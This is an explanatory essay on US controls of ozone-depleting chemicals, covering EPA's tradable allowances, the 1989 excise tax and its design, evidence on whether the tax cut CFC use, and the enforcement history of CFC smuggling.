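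The negotiators weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. A pound of CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in cars and kitchens, counted as one pound, a pound of the solvent CFC-113 as 0.8 pounds, and a pound of Halon-1301 as ten. A company could make more of one CFC and less of another as long as the weighted total stayed within the limit.

EPA's projections in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (Federal Register, 1987) show why the government wanted a treaty instead of a national law. Without controls, the atmosphere would lose about 40 percent of its ozone by 2075. The loss would still be about 20 percent if the United States alone halved its CFCs, but 1.3 percent if most countries followed the Montreal Protocol.

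The schedule soon became stricter. According to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*, the agency issued a rule in July 1992 to end production of CFCs and halons by January 2000. That November the treaty's members agreed to stop producing halons at the end of 1993 and CFCs at the end of 1995. A year later EPA adopted the treaty's earlier deadlines for most of the chemicals.

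### Free allowances for companies already in the business

Many thousands of businesses used CFCs, but EPA believed that only seven firms made the chemicals in the United States and that fewer than 20 had imported or exported them in bulk in 1986. The agency therefore applied the limit to producers and importers and left everyone else to face higher prices.

EPA proposed two kinds of allowance. A company would need both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each weighted kilogram it made, but only a consumption allowance for each one it imported. EPA would hand out both kinds free, in proportion to what each company had produced or imported in 1986, and reduce the producers' consumption allowances to reflect the country's exports.

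Suppose that in 1986 American producers made 100 units and exported 5, and importers brought in 10. National consumption was 105 units. The producers would receive 100 production allowances and 95 consumption allowances, and the importers would receive 10 consumption allowances. To make 100 units, the producers would need five more consumption allowances. They could buy these from the importers or earn them by exporting five units and proving to EPA that the goods had arrived.

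Companies could sell allowances to one another and had to send EPA monthly reports. The agency could treat each kilogram over a company's allowances as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000. A firm that had made no CFCs in 1986 could enter the trade only by buying allowances from one that had, so the allowances worked like licenses that only existing holders could supply.

EPA adopted this plan in August 1988. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) list the resulting allocation. Du Pont received 45.9 percent of the consumption allowances for CFCs and Allied-Signal received 24.4 percent. Three other domestic producers shared another 26 percent, and eight importers shared less than 4 percent. Du Pont and Great Lakes together held 83 percent of the allowances for halons.

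### Who would keep the higher price

Because EPA gave the allowances away, the extra profit created by the quota, known as scarcity rent, would go to the companies whose products damaged the ozone layer.

In December 1987 EPA estimated the rent under four scenarios, which differed mainly in how quickly users adopted low-cost ways to cut back. It projected that CFC and halon makers would gain between $2.0 billion and $5.7 billion from 1989 to 2000, in present value and 1985 dollars. EPA put these gains at about three times the real cost of reducing use, although the ratio was closer to two in its two middle scenarios. Even if producers held prices down and rationed supplies according to customers' past purchases, EPA expected them to gain nearly $1 billion or more over ten years.

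By the following August the official figure had grown to $7.2 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. If the money had been divided in proportion to CFC allowances, Du Pont would have received more than $3 billion.

David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called it "intolerable" that the companies responsible for the damage should profit from rules meant to stop it. EPA worried that if scarce CFCs earned more than the substitutes would, companies would have a reason to introduce the substitutes slowly.

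Du Pont denied there would be a windfall and said taking money from the industry would slow its work on alternatives. By then the company had promised to stop making CFCs, and it reported spending more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988, so it was not obviously stalling.

The trade commission's economists weren't persuaded by the argument about funding. They wrote that a company develops a new product because it expects it to be profitable, and that lenders will finance a profitable product whether or not the company has spare cash from an old one. They accepted that some conditions, such as heavy investment in plants with no other use, could shrink the windfall. But they also saw a risk in the market's concentration, because a company with nearly half the allowances would lower their value if it invented a good substitute, and it might hoard allowances to keep prices high.

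### Auctions, fees and the limits of EPA's power

EPA had considered telling each industry how to cut its use of the chemicals. It estimated that such controls would cost firms $227 million to set up and $122 million a year to run, while a system working through prices would cost at most a few million to set up and no more than $23.6 million a year to run. Controls on particular uses also could not guarantee compliance with the treaty limit, because uses that EPA did not regulate might grow.

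A fee on every pound could also let the country exceed its limit, if more buyers than expected chose to pay. But EPA could combine a fee with the allowances, using the allowances to fix the quantity and the fee to recover the rent.

The trade commission's staff preferred that EPA auction the allowances, because competitive bidding would establish their value. To set a fee, the agency would have to know the market price and each company's cost of making one more pound, which the companies would have reason to exaggerate. If the fee was too high, firms would make less than the treaty allowed, and if it was too low, they would keep part of the windfall.

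Opponents of an auction feared that large firms would outbid small ones and that speculators would drive up the price. The staff answered that allowances tend to end up with whoever values them most, no matter how EPA first distributes them, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have earned by selling it.

The agency also described a "zero revenue" auction, which would raise nothing for the Treasury. Each company would start with a provisional allotment and say how many allowances it would want at each price. EPA would find the price at which total demand equaled the national limit. Each company would then pay that price for its final allotment and receive the same price for its provisional one. A company that started with 100 allowances and wanted only 80 at a price of $1 would pay $80 and receive $100, for a net gain of $20. This would have produced a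 public price and avoided some legal problems, but left the windfall with whoever received the provisional allotments.

The legal problems arose because only Congress can tax, and EPA was relying on a general power to protect the upper atmosphere. The Justice Department thought EPA could hold an auction under existing law. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more doubtful. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, Hembra (1989), one of the office's directors, examined the three legal forms a charge might take.

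A user fee pays for a service that an agency provides to a particular person or company. Several lower courts had held that such a fee could not exceed the agency's costs. A charge meant to capture billions in scarcity profits would have far exceeded what EPA spent on issuing allowances.

A regulatory fee serves the regulation's purpose and can be much larger, but Congress must authorize it. In 1976 the Supreme Court let the President charge license fees on imported oil, because a trade law allowed him to adjust imports that threatened national security. Four years later a federal court struck down another presidential fee, designed to add ten cents to the price of every gallon of gasoline, because the same law did not cover domestic fuel.

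If the charge was a tax, EPA could impose it only if Congress had delegated part of its taxing power to the agency. The Supreme Court had ruled weeks before the testimony that Congress could do this if it gave the agency adequate standards. It was unclear whether the Clean Air Act met that test for a charge on CFCs.

Hembra warned that if EPA replaced the allowances with an auction and a court then voided the auction, the United States might miss its treaty limits. He recommended that Congress settle the matter, and members had already introduced several bills.

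### The tax in the 1989 budget law

In the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, signed in December 1989, Congress taxed eight ozone-depleting chemicals from January 1, 1990, and left EPA's allowances in place. For a Congress writing a budget, a tax had advantages over an auction because lawmakers could set the rate themselves and the IRS already collected taxes on petroleum and industrial chemicals to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. The main weakness of a fee is that it doesn't guarantee a quantity, but this mattered much less because the allowances already did.

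The money from the tax went into the general fund. EPA's allowances for CFCs came to about 304 million weighted kilograms, or 670 million pounds. At the starting rate of $1.37 a pound, the tax would have raised about $920 million a year if companies had used every allowance and owed tax on every pound, but Congress exempted some uses. The actual tax was $580 million in 1992 and $757 million in 1993, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. In 1993 it made up 44 percent of all federal environmental excises, more than the taxes on petroleum.

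The formula, in the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of tax*, has two terms:

tax per pound = base amount × ozone-depletion factor

The factors are the weights EPA used for its allowances, so a company calculated its tax and its quota in the same unit. A chemical ten times as damaging as another used up ten times the allowance and, under the full formula, was taxed ten times as much.

The base amount of the tax was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and 1991, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. In 1990 Congress added twelve more chemicals at separate rates, and by 1992 the base was $1.67 for the original CFCs and $1.37 for the newer additions. The Energy Policy Act of October 1992 set a single base of $3.35 for 1993, which doubled the rate for the original CFCs on January 1. It raised the base to $4.35 for 1994 and $5.35 for 1995, with increases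 of 45 cents every year after that.

| Chemical and factor | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 (1.0) | $1.67 | $3.35 | $4.35 | $5.35 | $19.30 |
| CFC-113 (0.8) | $1.34 | $2.68 | $3.48 | $4.28 | $15.44 |
| Halon-1301 (10.0) | $0.25 | $0.25 | $43.50 | $53.50 | $193.00 |

In 1995, the tax on CFC-12 was $5.35 × 1.0, or $5.35 a pound, and the tax on Halon-1301 was $5.35 × 10, or $53.50 a pound. Congress delayed applying the full formula to halons, charging buyers nothing in 1990 and about 25 cents a pound from 1991 to 1993. The rate then rose more than 170-fold on January 1, 1994, the day after the treaty's deadline for ending halon production.

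Makers of rigid foam insulation were also taxed lightly at first, paying nothing in 1990 and about 25 cents for the next three years. Both concessions went to users who lacked good substitutes. In 1989 no other fire-extinguishing substance matched halon's useful properties, and insulation made without CFCs saved less energy. Congress later gave reduced rates to makers of gas for sterilizing medical instruments, for 1993 only, and to makers of asthma inhalers, as the IRS's *Final Regs Relating to Taxes on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1995) explain. Governments and schools paid the full tax.

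The tax did not apply to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the closest substitutes. HCFC-22 has about 5 percent of CFC-12's capacity to destroy ozone, so the same formula would have set its tax at about 17 cents a pound in 1993. By leaving it out, Congress widened the price gap that was pushing users away from CFCs.

The yearly 45-cent increase kept inflation from eroding the tax, as it had eroded the $200 firearms tax. The formula still appears in a 2026 copy of the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of tax*. The base has risen 3.6-fold since 1995, while consumer prices have roughly doubled. Few companies owe the tax now because the phase-out ended nearly all production of the taxed chemicals.

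### Imported products and warehouse stocks

A tax on chemicals alone would have given foreign manufacturers an advantage. An American factory would have paid tax on the CFC-12 in its refrigerators, while a foreign factory could have filled its refrigerators with untaxed CFC-12 and shipped them to the United States. The quota had the same gap, since the Protocol counted only bulk chemicals and EPA required no allowance to import a refrigerator that contained them.

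Congress closed the gap in the tax by also covering imported products made with the chemicals. An importer owed the tax that would have applied if the chemicals used to make the product had been sold in the United States on the day the importer sold the product. In 1993, the tax on an imported car air conditioner containing two pounds of CFC-12 was $6.70. The tax also covered chemicals used in manufacturing that did not remain in the product, such as CFC-113 that a foreign factory had used to wash circuit boards.

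Customs officers can't tell by looking at a circuit board how much solvent a factory used on it. The IRS's *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Tax* (1990) dealt with this in three steps:

1. An importer who could determine the actual weight of the chemicals used paid tax on that weight.
2. Otherwise the importer used a standard weight from an official table of taxable products, which the IRS had built from information supplied by industry.
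3. If the table gave no weight for the product, the importer paid 1 percent of its value on entry.

The tax did not apply to products missing from the table, but manufacturers could ask the IRS to change the list. The IRS also ignored packaging. Foreign firms shipped goods in foam that other factories had made with CFCs, but taxing the foam separately looked too difficult to administer. Congress let the IRS exempt products made with trivial amounts of the chemicals, unless the chemicals, other than the solvent methyl chloroform, were used for refrigeration, aerosols, foam or electronic components.

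The 1 percent default was crude, since the tax on a $1,000 product was $10 whether the factory had used a few ounces of the chemicals or several pounds. But it gave importers a reason to find out the true weight when that would lower their tax, and the government could still tax the product when they couldn't find out.

A second loophole was that dealers, knowing the rate would rise, could stock up in December at the old rate and sell in January at the new price. Congress blocked this with a floor stocks tax, which is a tax on goods already in storage when a rate changes. Each January 1, anyone who held the chemicals for sale or for use in manufacturing, other than the original manufacturer or importer, owed the difference between the new tax and the tax already paid.

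On January 1, 1993, the tax on CFC-12 rose from $1.67 to $3.35 a pound, so a dealer with 10,000 pounds in stock owed the difference of $1.68 a pound, or $16,800. Under the 1990 rules, holders with less than 400 pounds usually owed nothing. CFC-12 in the cooling coils of a finished air conditioner was exempt because it was already serving its purpose there, but a 14-ounce can for recharging an air conditioner was not.

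Collecting the tax at the factory or the port limited the number of taxpayers, but the two anti-avoidance rules, which taxed imported products and stocks, added many more. In 1993 the tax on chemicals made or imported came from 197 businesses and supplied 83 percent of the revenue. Another 533 paid $81 million on imported products, and 1,032 paid $48 million on stocks. The two rules were worth more than the revenue they raised if they stopped other firms from moving production abroad or stockpiling.

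### Recycled chemicals, feedstocks and exports

Congress exempted chemicals recovered in the United States for reuse. In 1995 a pound of CFC-12 drained from an old air conditioner therefore had a $5.35 tax advantage over a new pound, which could help pay for recovering it. The exemption did not extend to used CFCs from abroad, although the Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* now exempts two recycled halons if they come from countries that signed the Protocol.

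The tax also exempted feedstocks, chemicals that a factory entirely consumes in making another chemical. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, was the raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12. When used this way it never reached the atmosphere, and EPA left feedstocks out of its quota for the same reason. Without the exemption, companies would have paid tax on both the ingredient and the product. To buy a feedstock tax-free, a company gave its supplier a signed certificate and risked prosecution if the certificate was fraudulent.

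Exporters received only a limited exemption. The IRS took the share of output each producer had exported in 1986 and applied it to the maximum quantity EPA allowed the company to make in the current year. The tax on the resulting quantity capped the benefit the company could claim for exports from its ordinary production. A company that had exported 10 percent of its output in 1986 and was allowed to make 80 million weighted pounds in 1993 could export up to eight million of them tax-free, saving $26.8 million at $3.35 a pound. Congress allowed more for exports that used extra production allowances from EPA, and for chemicals the company had imported and paid tax on.

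The cap stopped producers from escaping the tax by exporting more and more of their quota. It also left some exports taxed, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The best defense is probably that the tax applied to a manufacturer's first sale or use of every pound, regardless of destination, and so was not aimed at exports.

### What a tax does on top of a quota

A simple example shows how the tax and the allowances worked together. Suppose a pound of CFC-12 costs 70 cents to make, however much a company produces, and EPA's quota limits supply so that buyers bid the price up to $1.50. Before the tax, the company earns 80 cents of scarcity rent on each pound.

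| Tax per pound | Price to buyers | Rent left to the company | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $0.80 | Full quota |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.30 | Full quota |
| $0.80 | $1.50 | None | Full quota |
| $1.37 | $2.07 | None | Less than the quota |

A 50-cent tax does not raise the price. Buyers were already paying the most they would pay for the quantity allowed, so if the company charged $2.00, some of its chemicals would go unsold. The company still earns 30 cents a pound after the tax, so it keeps making everything its allowances permit. The tax moves 50 cents a pound from the company to the Treasury.

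The same holds until the tax reaches 80 cents and takes all the rent. Above that, the company would lose money selling at $1.50, so the price has to rise to cover the cost and the tax. With a tax of $1.37 the price is $2.07, or 38 percent higher. Some buyers stop buying, and output falls below the quota. If each 1 percent increase in price cut purchases by about half a percent, companies would sell about 85 percent of the permitted amount. Allowances would then be worth nothing, because no company would need more than it had.

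Let *c* be the cost of a pound, *t* the tax, and *q* the price the quota alone would produce. Buyers pay the larger of *q* and *c* + *t*. The company's rent is *q* − *c* − *t*, or zero if that is negative.

The result can reverse as the quota tightens. If EPA cut the allowances until the quota alone would push the price to $3.00, a company paying the $1.37 tax would again earn rent of 93 cents a pound. The quota would then set the quantity, and the tax would recover part of the windfall. If the tax stays the same while the quota shrinks toward zero, companies keep more and more profit, which is a good reason to raise the tax as the phase-out speeds up. Congress raised it in 1992, eight months after President Bush announced that the United States would phase out the chemicals faster than the treaty required.

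The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence had worked out the general theory of combining permits with fees in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). A regulator rarely knows what it will cost firms to cut pollution, so a quota alone could push the price ruinously high, and a fee alone could allow a dangerous amount of pollution. They proposed issuing tradable permits, charging firms a penalty for pollution beyond their permits, and paying them a subsidy for permits they did not use. The penalty would cap the price of permits, and the subsidy would set a minimum.

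The ozone scheme had a price floor but no ceiling. The tax applied to every pound, including pounds covered by an allowance, so it kept discouraging use even if substitutes turned out to be cheap and the quota no longer limited production. But no company could lawfully exceed its allowances by paying more, so nothing capped the price if substitutes turned out to be expensive. Because a treaty fixed each country's maximum, Congress could hardly have let companies pay to exceed the quota.

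EPA's forecasts suggest that the tax was larger than it needed to be to capture the windfall. In 1987 the agency expected the freeze to add nothing to CFC prices in 1989, and the later cuts to add $1.00 to $2.49 a pound by 1994, in 1985 dollars. The forecast for 1989 was probably too low, because output of CFC-12 rose 14 percent from 1986 to 1987, so freezing it at the 1986 level meant cutting it. Still, if the windfall in 1990 was near zero, buyers bore most of that year's tax of $1.37 a pound. By 1994 the tax was $4.35, or a little over $3 in 1985 dollars. That was above the highest forecast, but by then a much tighter quota may have pushed the windfall above that forecast too.

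The trade commission's economists would have called this an error, since firms would cut back further than the government had decided they should. By EPA's 1987 figures, the benefit was small. An American cut of 80 percent instead of 50 would have saved only another 0.1 percent of the ozone layer by 2075. But governments soon concluded that the original limits were too loose, so a tax that pushed output below them achieved some of the next treaty's cuts early. Hoerner, who studied the tax as a model for others, credits it with production cuts "well beyond" those the Protocol required.

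## Did the tax reduce the use of ozone-depleting chemicals?

The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals probably cut their use between 1990 and 1993, but by less than Hoerner's comparison with the Montreal Protocol suggests. In those years American companies made far fewer CFCs than the law allowed, and so did companies in countries that relied on other controls. From 1994 the legal limits were tight enough to explain most of the decline without the tax.

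### Output and the legal limits

Seattle Central College's *Production of CFCs in the US* gives the output the United States reported to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), in metric tons weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone. The table shows these figures beside the tax rate and the limits, which are percentages of the 1986 level.

| Year | Tax per pound of CFC-12 | US output (weighted tons) | Share of 1986 output | Treaty limit | US limit |
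|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | None | 320,436 | 103% | 100% from July | 100% from July |
| 1990 | $1.37 | 199,697 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 1991 | $1.37 | 172,164 | 55% | 100% | 85% |
| 1992 | $1.67 | 152,730 | 49% | 100% | 80% |
| 1993 | $3.35 | 127,712 | 41% | 100% | 75% |
| 1994 | $4.35 | 78,208 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1995 | $5.35 | 34,728 | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| 1996 | $5.80 | 676 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

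The treaty limits changed twice. The original Protocol required a 20 percent cut in mid-1993, but the 1990 revision required only the freeze until a 50 percent cut in 1995, according to UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992). The 1992 revision then added a 75 percent cut in 1994 and a phase-out in 1996 (UNEP, *Annex A*). Congress had set lower limits of its own in the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990, and EPA divided them among companies as shrinking allowances (EPA 1992).

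Hoerner's claim that output fell well below the Protocol's limits is correct for 1990 to 1993. American companies made about 652,000 weighted tons in those four years, while the treaty allowed 1,244,000. The difference is nearly two years of output at the 1986 rate. Part of the difference reflects stricter American limits, but companies also made about 405,000 tons less than those limits allowed.

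These unused allowances help settle a disagreement, described by Boroshok in the IRS paper on 1993, over whether the tax cut use further than the quota did or only collected windfall profits that producers would have earned under the quota. Between 1990 and 1993 companies made only about two-thirds of the permitted quantity, so the quota was not creating much of a windfall. In 1994 output matched the limit almost exactly, and from then on the windfall view fits better.

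CFC output in 1995 was less than half the production limit, but the tax was probably not the reason, because CFC prices were rising well above the tax rate. Producers had to close their plants that December and may have wound them down early. Dealers also had large stocks to sell.

The sharp drop in 1990, the tax's first year, looks like its clearest effect, but 1989 is a problematic year to measure it from. The freeze began only that July, so companies could build up stocks without a limit for the first six months. UNEP also revised its figure for the year. Its 1992 report put American output in 1989 at 242,486 unweighted tons, 26 percent below 1986. *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) gave 334,400 tons, slightly above 1986. If the first figure were right, most of the fall by 1990 would have come before the tax. The later series agrees with the corrected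 figure, so it shows the drop in 1990.

### Prices before and after the ban

The 1990 tax was about twice the price of the product, so buyers paid about three times as much if producers passed all of it on. Output fell 38 percent that year. If the tax caused the whole drop, each 1 percent rise in price reduced purchases by a little over 0.4 percent, which is plausible.

The tax was a much smaller part of the price once production had stopped. The IRS's next paper, Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, reported that CFCs retailed at $28 to $40 a pound. The 1996 tax of $5.80 a pound was 15 to 21 percent of that. Even allowing for dealers' margins, most of the price increase since 1990 came from scarcity.

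Car owners, the largest group of users, hardly responded to the tax. CFC-12, the refrigerant in car air conditioners, supplied almost two-thirds of the tax revenue. About 90 million cars on American roads had air conditioners, and by the end of 1995 owners had converted only 5,000 of them to a substitute. *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen 2013) puts the cost of a conversion at $250. If a recharge took two pounds of CFC-12, the 1995 tax added $10.70 to the bill. Even with CFC-12 at $40 a pound, an owner would have needed more than three recharges to recover the cost of converting.

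Drivers stopped using CFC-12 mainly by buying new cars, whose air conditioners used a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), a refrigerant that does not destroy ozone. Car makers needed years to redesign the air conditioners and knew that production of CFC-12 was ending, so the coming ban explains the switch better than the tax does. Owners of large buildings moved faster, replacing about 26 percent of CFC chillers by the same date. Building managers compare operating costs over many years, while car owners usually think about the air conditioner only when it stops working.

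### Other reasons for the fall

The prospect of a ban is the most serious rival explanation. In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Congress adopted a phase-out that November, and in February 1992 President Bush announced a faster one. A factory choosing new equipment in 1991 had good reason to avoid CFCs regardless of the tax rate.

Worldwide output of CFC-113, a solvent used for cleaning electronics, was 81 percent lower in 1993 than in 1989, according to chemical company figures posted by the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat. Output of CFC-12, a refrigerant, fell 43 percent over the same period. Manufacturers could redesign a cleaning line in a few years, but millions of existing refrigerators and cars still needed CFC-12. The ease of switching seems to have mattered more than the tax rate, which was lower for CFC-113 than for CFC-12.

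The expectation of future cuts explains the timing of the decline less well. Companies had known since 1987 that the treaty would halve production by 1998, yet American output was higher in 1989 than in 1986. The decline began in the year the tax took effect, although that was also the first full year of the treaty's freeze.

New chemical substitutes cannot explain the drop in use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990. Companies worldwide made only 189 tons of HFC-134a, the new refrigerant for cars, that year. Output of HCFC-22, the established alternative in many air conditioners, fell slightly. Users must have cut leaks and waste, reused what they had or switched to something outside this family of chemicals. Output of HFC-134a later rose to 26,526 tons in 1993 and 73,769 tons in 1995.

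Industry pledges are also a weak explanation for the early decline. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, but a promise about an end date did not oblige it to cut output in any particular year. The promise may explain more of the shortfall in 1995, when the end date was months away.

The American recession from July 1990 to March 1991 was too mild to explain much of the 38 percent drop. The economy shrank by less than 2 percent, and even if CFC use had fallen five times as much, the recession would account for less than ten percentage points of the drop. CFC output also kept falling after the recovery began.

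### Countries that did not use the tax

The best check is to compare the United States with countries that controlled CFCs in other ways. The table uses UNEP's 1989 and 1990 figures for consumption (production plus imports minus exports). The American figure for 1990 comes from *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons*, IndexMundi's repost of UN statistics.

| Country | 1989, share of 1986 | 1990, share of 1986 | Fall during 1990 |
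|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 104% | 65% | 38% |
| Canada | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| Australia | 97% | 50% | 48% |
| Austria | 76% | 23% | 69% |

Canada relied on regulations, and Australia on several controls, including bans on importing aerosols, packaging foam and other products made with CFCs. Both countries had hardly reduced consumption before 1990, then made large cuts in a single year. Canada is the closest match to the United States, but comparing the two may understate the American tax's effect. American importers owed the tax on many Canadian goods made with CFCs, which gave Canadian manufacturers a reason to reduce their use of CFCs.

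The Canadian figures suggest a low estimate of the tax's effect. If American consumption had fallen 30 percent in 1990, as Canada's did, it would have been about 222,000 tons, but it was 198,000. On that basis the tax accounts for about a fifth of the year's decline.

Comparing 1990 with 1991 gives a high estimate. The tax on the original CFCs did not change in 1991, but American consumption still fell 12 percent. If consumption would also have fallen 12 percent in 1990 without the tax, the tax accounts for about two-thirds of that year's 38 percent decline. This is probably too high, because some of the 1989 consumption was stockpiling before the freeze. The true share is probably between a fifth and two-thirds, and these figures don't support a much narrower range.

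Consumption fell 12 percent in 1991, 17 percent in 1992 and 23 percent in 1993. The tax rate doubled in January 1993, so the faster decline that year supports the idea that price mattered. Production fell only 16 percent in 1993 because net exports roughly doubled, from about 8,000 tons to 16,000. But President Bush's announcement and the treaty's new deadline had also come in 1992, so the tax was only part of the reason for the faster decline in consumption.

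Like the United States, the European Community gave companies tradable quotas, but it had no Community-wide tax. In 1989 its CFC consumption was already 25 percent below the 1986 level, while American consumption was 4 percent above it. By 1991 the developed countries that had reported to UNEP had cut consumption of CFCs and halons by an average of 45 percent. The United States had cut its CFC consumption by 43 percent. Austria and Sweden had cut nearly 80 percent, and French production was down almost 62 percent.

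Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. A British minister told Parliament that the UK had halved its consumption between 1986 and 1989, but UNEP's 1992 report put the reduction at 27 percent.

Europe also had an easier start. The United States had stopped using CFCs in most aerosols before 1986, so its companies had to make cuts in refrigeration, foam and solvents. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, points out that European companies could meet much of their obligation by removing CFCs from spray cans. He adds that CFCs seem to have cost less in Europe, which may mean that the cuts were cheaper there or that direct controls accounted for more of the reduction. Some member states had taxes or deposit schemes of their own, so Europe does not show the effect of quotas alone.

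European consumption of CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning rose by 4 percent between 1986 and 1991, according to *Europe accelerates CFC phaseout, Germany scuttles eco-audit plan*. European governments responded by tightening the quota to require an 85 percent cut by January 1994 and a complete phase-out a year later, both stricter than the treaty required.

Subtracting American output from the companies' worldwide total gives the output of producers elsewhere, which fell by a weighted 29 percent in 1990 and 52 percent between 1989 and 1993. American output fell 38 percent and 60 percent over the same periods. The United States therefore did somewhat better than other producing countries, even though it lacked their easy savings in aerosols. This fits a tax that helped but was not the main cause of the decline.

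### Why revenue fell as the rate rose

The tax raised about $360 million in its first year, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. That was less than 40 percent of the $920 million it would have raised if companies had sold all the CFCs their allowances permitted and every use had been taxed. Lower output explains part of the gap, and Congress's exemptions explain much of the rest. The figures below for later years come from Boroshok's IRS papers.

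| Year | Revenue from the tax | Businesses reporting it | Pounds of chemicals sold or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $580 million | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1993 | $757 million | 1,605 | 375 million |
| 1994 | $612 million | 1,363 | Not reported |
| 1995 | $515 million | 1,409 | 135 million |

Businesses reported this tax on the same form as the federal taxes on petroleum and industrial chemicals. In 1993, 2,539 businesses filed more than 5,300 of these forms, and almost two-thirds of the businesses owed the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1995, 2,216 businesses filed 5,136 forms. The 20 companies that owed the most in environmental taxes supplied $514 million of the $757 million in 1993.

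From 1993 to 1995, the average tax on ozone-depleting chemicals sold or used in the United States rose about 70 percent, from $1.68 to $2.88 a pound. But the number of pounds fell 64 percent, so revenue from those sales dropped from $629 million to $389 million. The averages are well below the rate for CFC-12 because the total included large quantities of methyl chloroform, a solvent that Congress taxed at only 21 cents a pound in 1993.

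Revenue from the tax on CFC-12 fell 31 percent in 1994 although the rate rose 30 percent, so the taxed quantity dropped by nearly half. This does not show that the higher rate caused the drop. The quota cut permitted output to a quarter of its 1986 level that year, so those sales would have been lost even if Congress had left the rate at $3.35 a pound, and the government would have collected even less revenue.

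Stocks of the chemicals, by contrast, rose. On January 1, 1994, dealers and manufacturers held 58 million pounds subject to the floor stocks tax (the charge on inventory when the rate rises), 35 percent more than a year earlier, and the total rose again to 62 million pounds in 1995. Boroshok estimated the eventual stockpile of CFCs at 90 to 150 million pounds and reported that chemical, automobile and packaging manufacturers held about 90 percent of it, which they had committed to large customers under long-term contracts. Small repair businesses competed for the rest.

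The stockpile also weakens the link between production and harm to the ozone layer. A pound made in 1994 and sold in 1998 counts toward 1994 production but can escape into the air years later.

The tax has had little to apply to since 1996. American companies made 243 weighted tons of CFCs in 1998, less than a thousandth of the 1986 amount, and consumption after that was mostly for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Holders of old stock still owe the yearly increase in the tax. At 45 cents a pound, a wholesaler with 10,000 pounds of new CFC-12 from before the ban owes $4,500 each January. A manufacturer or importer pays the full rate on its own stock on the day it sells, so waiting does not avoid the tax.

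### Smuggling

The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to phase out CFCs, so factories there could legally make what American companies could not. Anyone who smuggled those CFCs into the United States avoided both the tax and the need for an allowance. In 1995 the tax alone was $5.35 a pound, or $107,000 on a 20,000-pound shipment.

Pasfield and Paeffgen write that illegal CFCs were second only to cocaine in the port of Miami in the mid-1990s. EPA carefully checked the reports of companies that had allowances, but it did not know that companies without any were importing too. Customs officers knew who was importing CFCs but not that an allowance was required, so at first smugglers hardly needed to hide anything.

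A border agent in Miami noticed the problem after a mechanic replaced the air conditioning in her car. Back at work, she was struck by how much of the chemical was entering South Florida and called EPA, which told her that many of the importers were operating illegally. By 1997 the agencies were working together against the illegal trade, and Pasfield and Paeffgen credit the agencies' response with eventually curtailing it.

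The amount smuggled is uncertain. Pasfield and Paeffgen refer to hundreds of thousands of pounds that entered the country largely undetected. Even 900,000 pounds would have been only about half a percent of the 160 million pounds legally consumed in 1994, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to cocaine. The true amount may have been several times larger. But smuggling on any scale they describe could not explain the nearly 900 million pounds of allowances that went unused from 1990 to 1993.

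As enforcement improved, smugglers turned to false papers. Importers could bring in used CFCs without an allowance, so smugglers labeled new chemicals as recycled. They also declared full cylinders empty or described them as returned merchandise. Some sent cargo through an intermediate port, sold the chemicals there and let the empty containers continue to the stated destination.

One of the largest frauds involved Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing chemical taxed at $62.50 a pound in 1997. China supplied more of it to the United States than any other country that year, and almost every shipment was labeled as recycled. Investigators became suspicious because China's only plant for recycling the chemical could not have produced that much. Exporters had mixed new halon with recycled halon and divided the shipments among many companies. The scheme lasted about a year.

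Falsely labeling halon as recycled avoided both the tax and the quota, because from 1997 Congress exempted recycled Halon-1301 from countries that had signed the Protocol. Falsely labeling CFCs avoided only the quota, because imported used CFCs were still taxable. A smuggler who declared them as imports would have owed the excise even if EPA accepted that they were recycled. Anyone who sold smuggled CFCs untaxed had committed a tax offense as well as an import offense, which gave prosecutors a second basis for a case. The firearms tax had similarly let the government prosecute gangsters for unpaid tax.

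Between 1990 and 1993, when companies had allowances to spare, a smuggler's main advantage was avoiding the tax. After 1995 the ban kept lawful importers of new CFCs out of the market, and retail prices of $28 to $40 a pound left a large margin even for someone who paid the $5.80 tax. Repealing the tax in 1996 would have reduced a smuggler's profit only slightly, because scarcity kept prices high.

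Smuggled supplies also held prices down, which is one reason so few drivers converted their cars. Weak enforcement thus undid some of what the tax and the quota were meant to achieve together.

### What others have taken from the case

Pasfield and Paeffgen wrote about the chemicals to warn lawmakers who were considering a carbon tax. They recommend funding training and investigators in the same law that creates the tax, and they doubt that a tax alone can create a market for alternatives. Their evidence on car owners supports that doubt, but it is less relevant to manufacturers, who had the staff and time to plan around a rising price.

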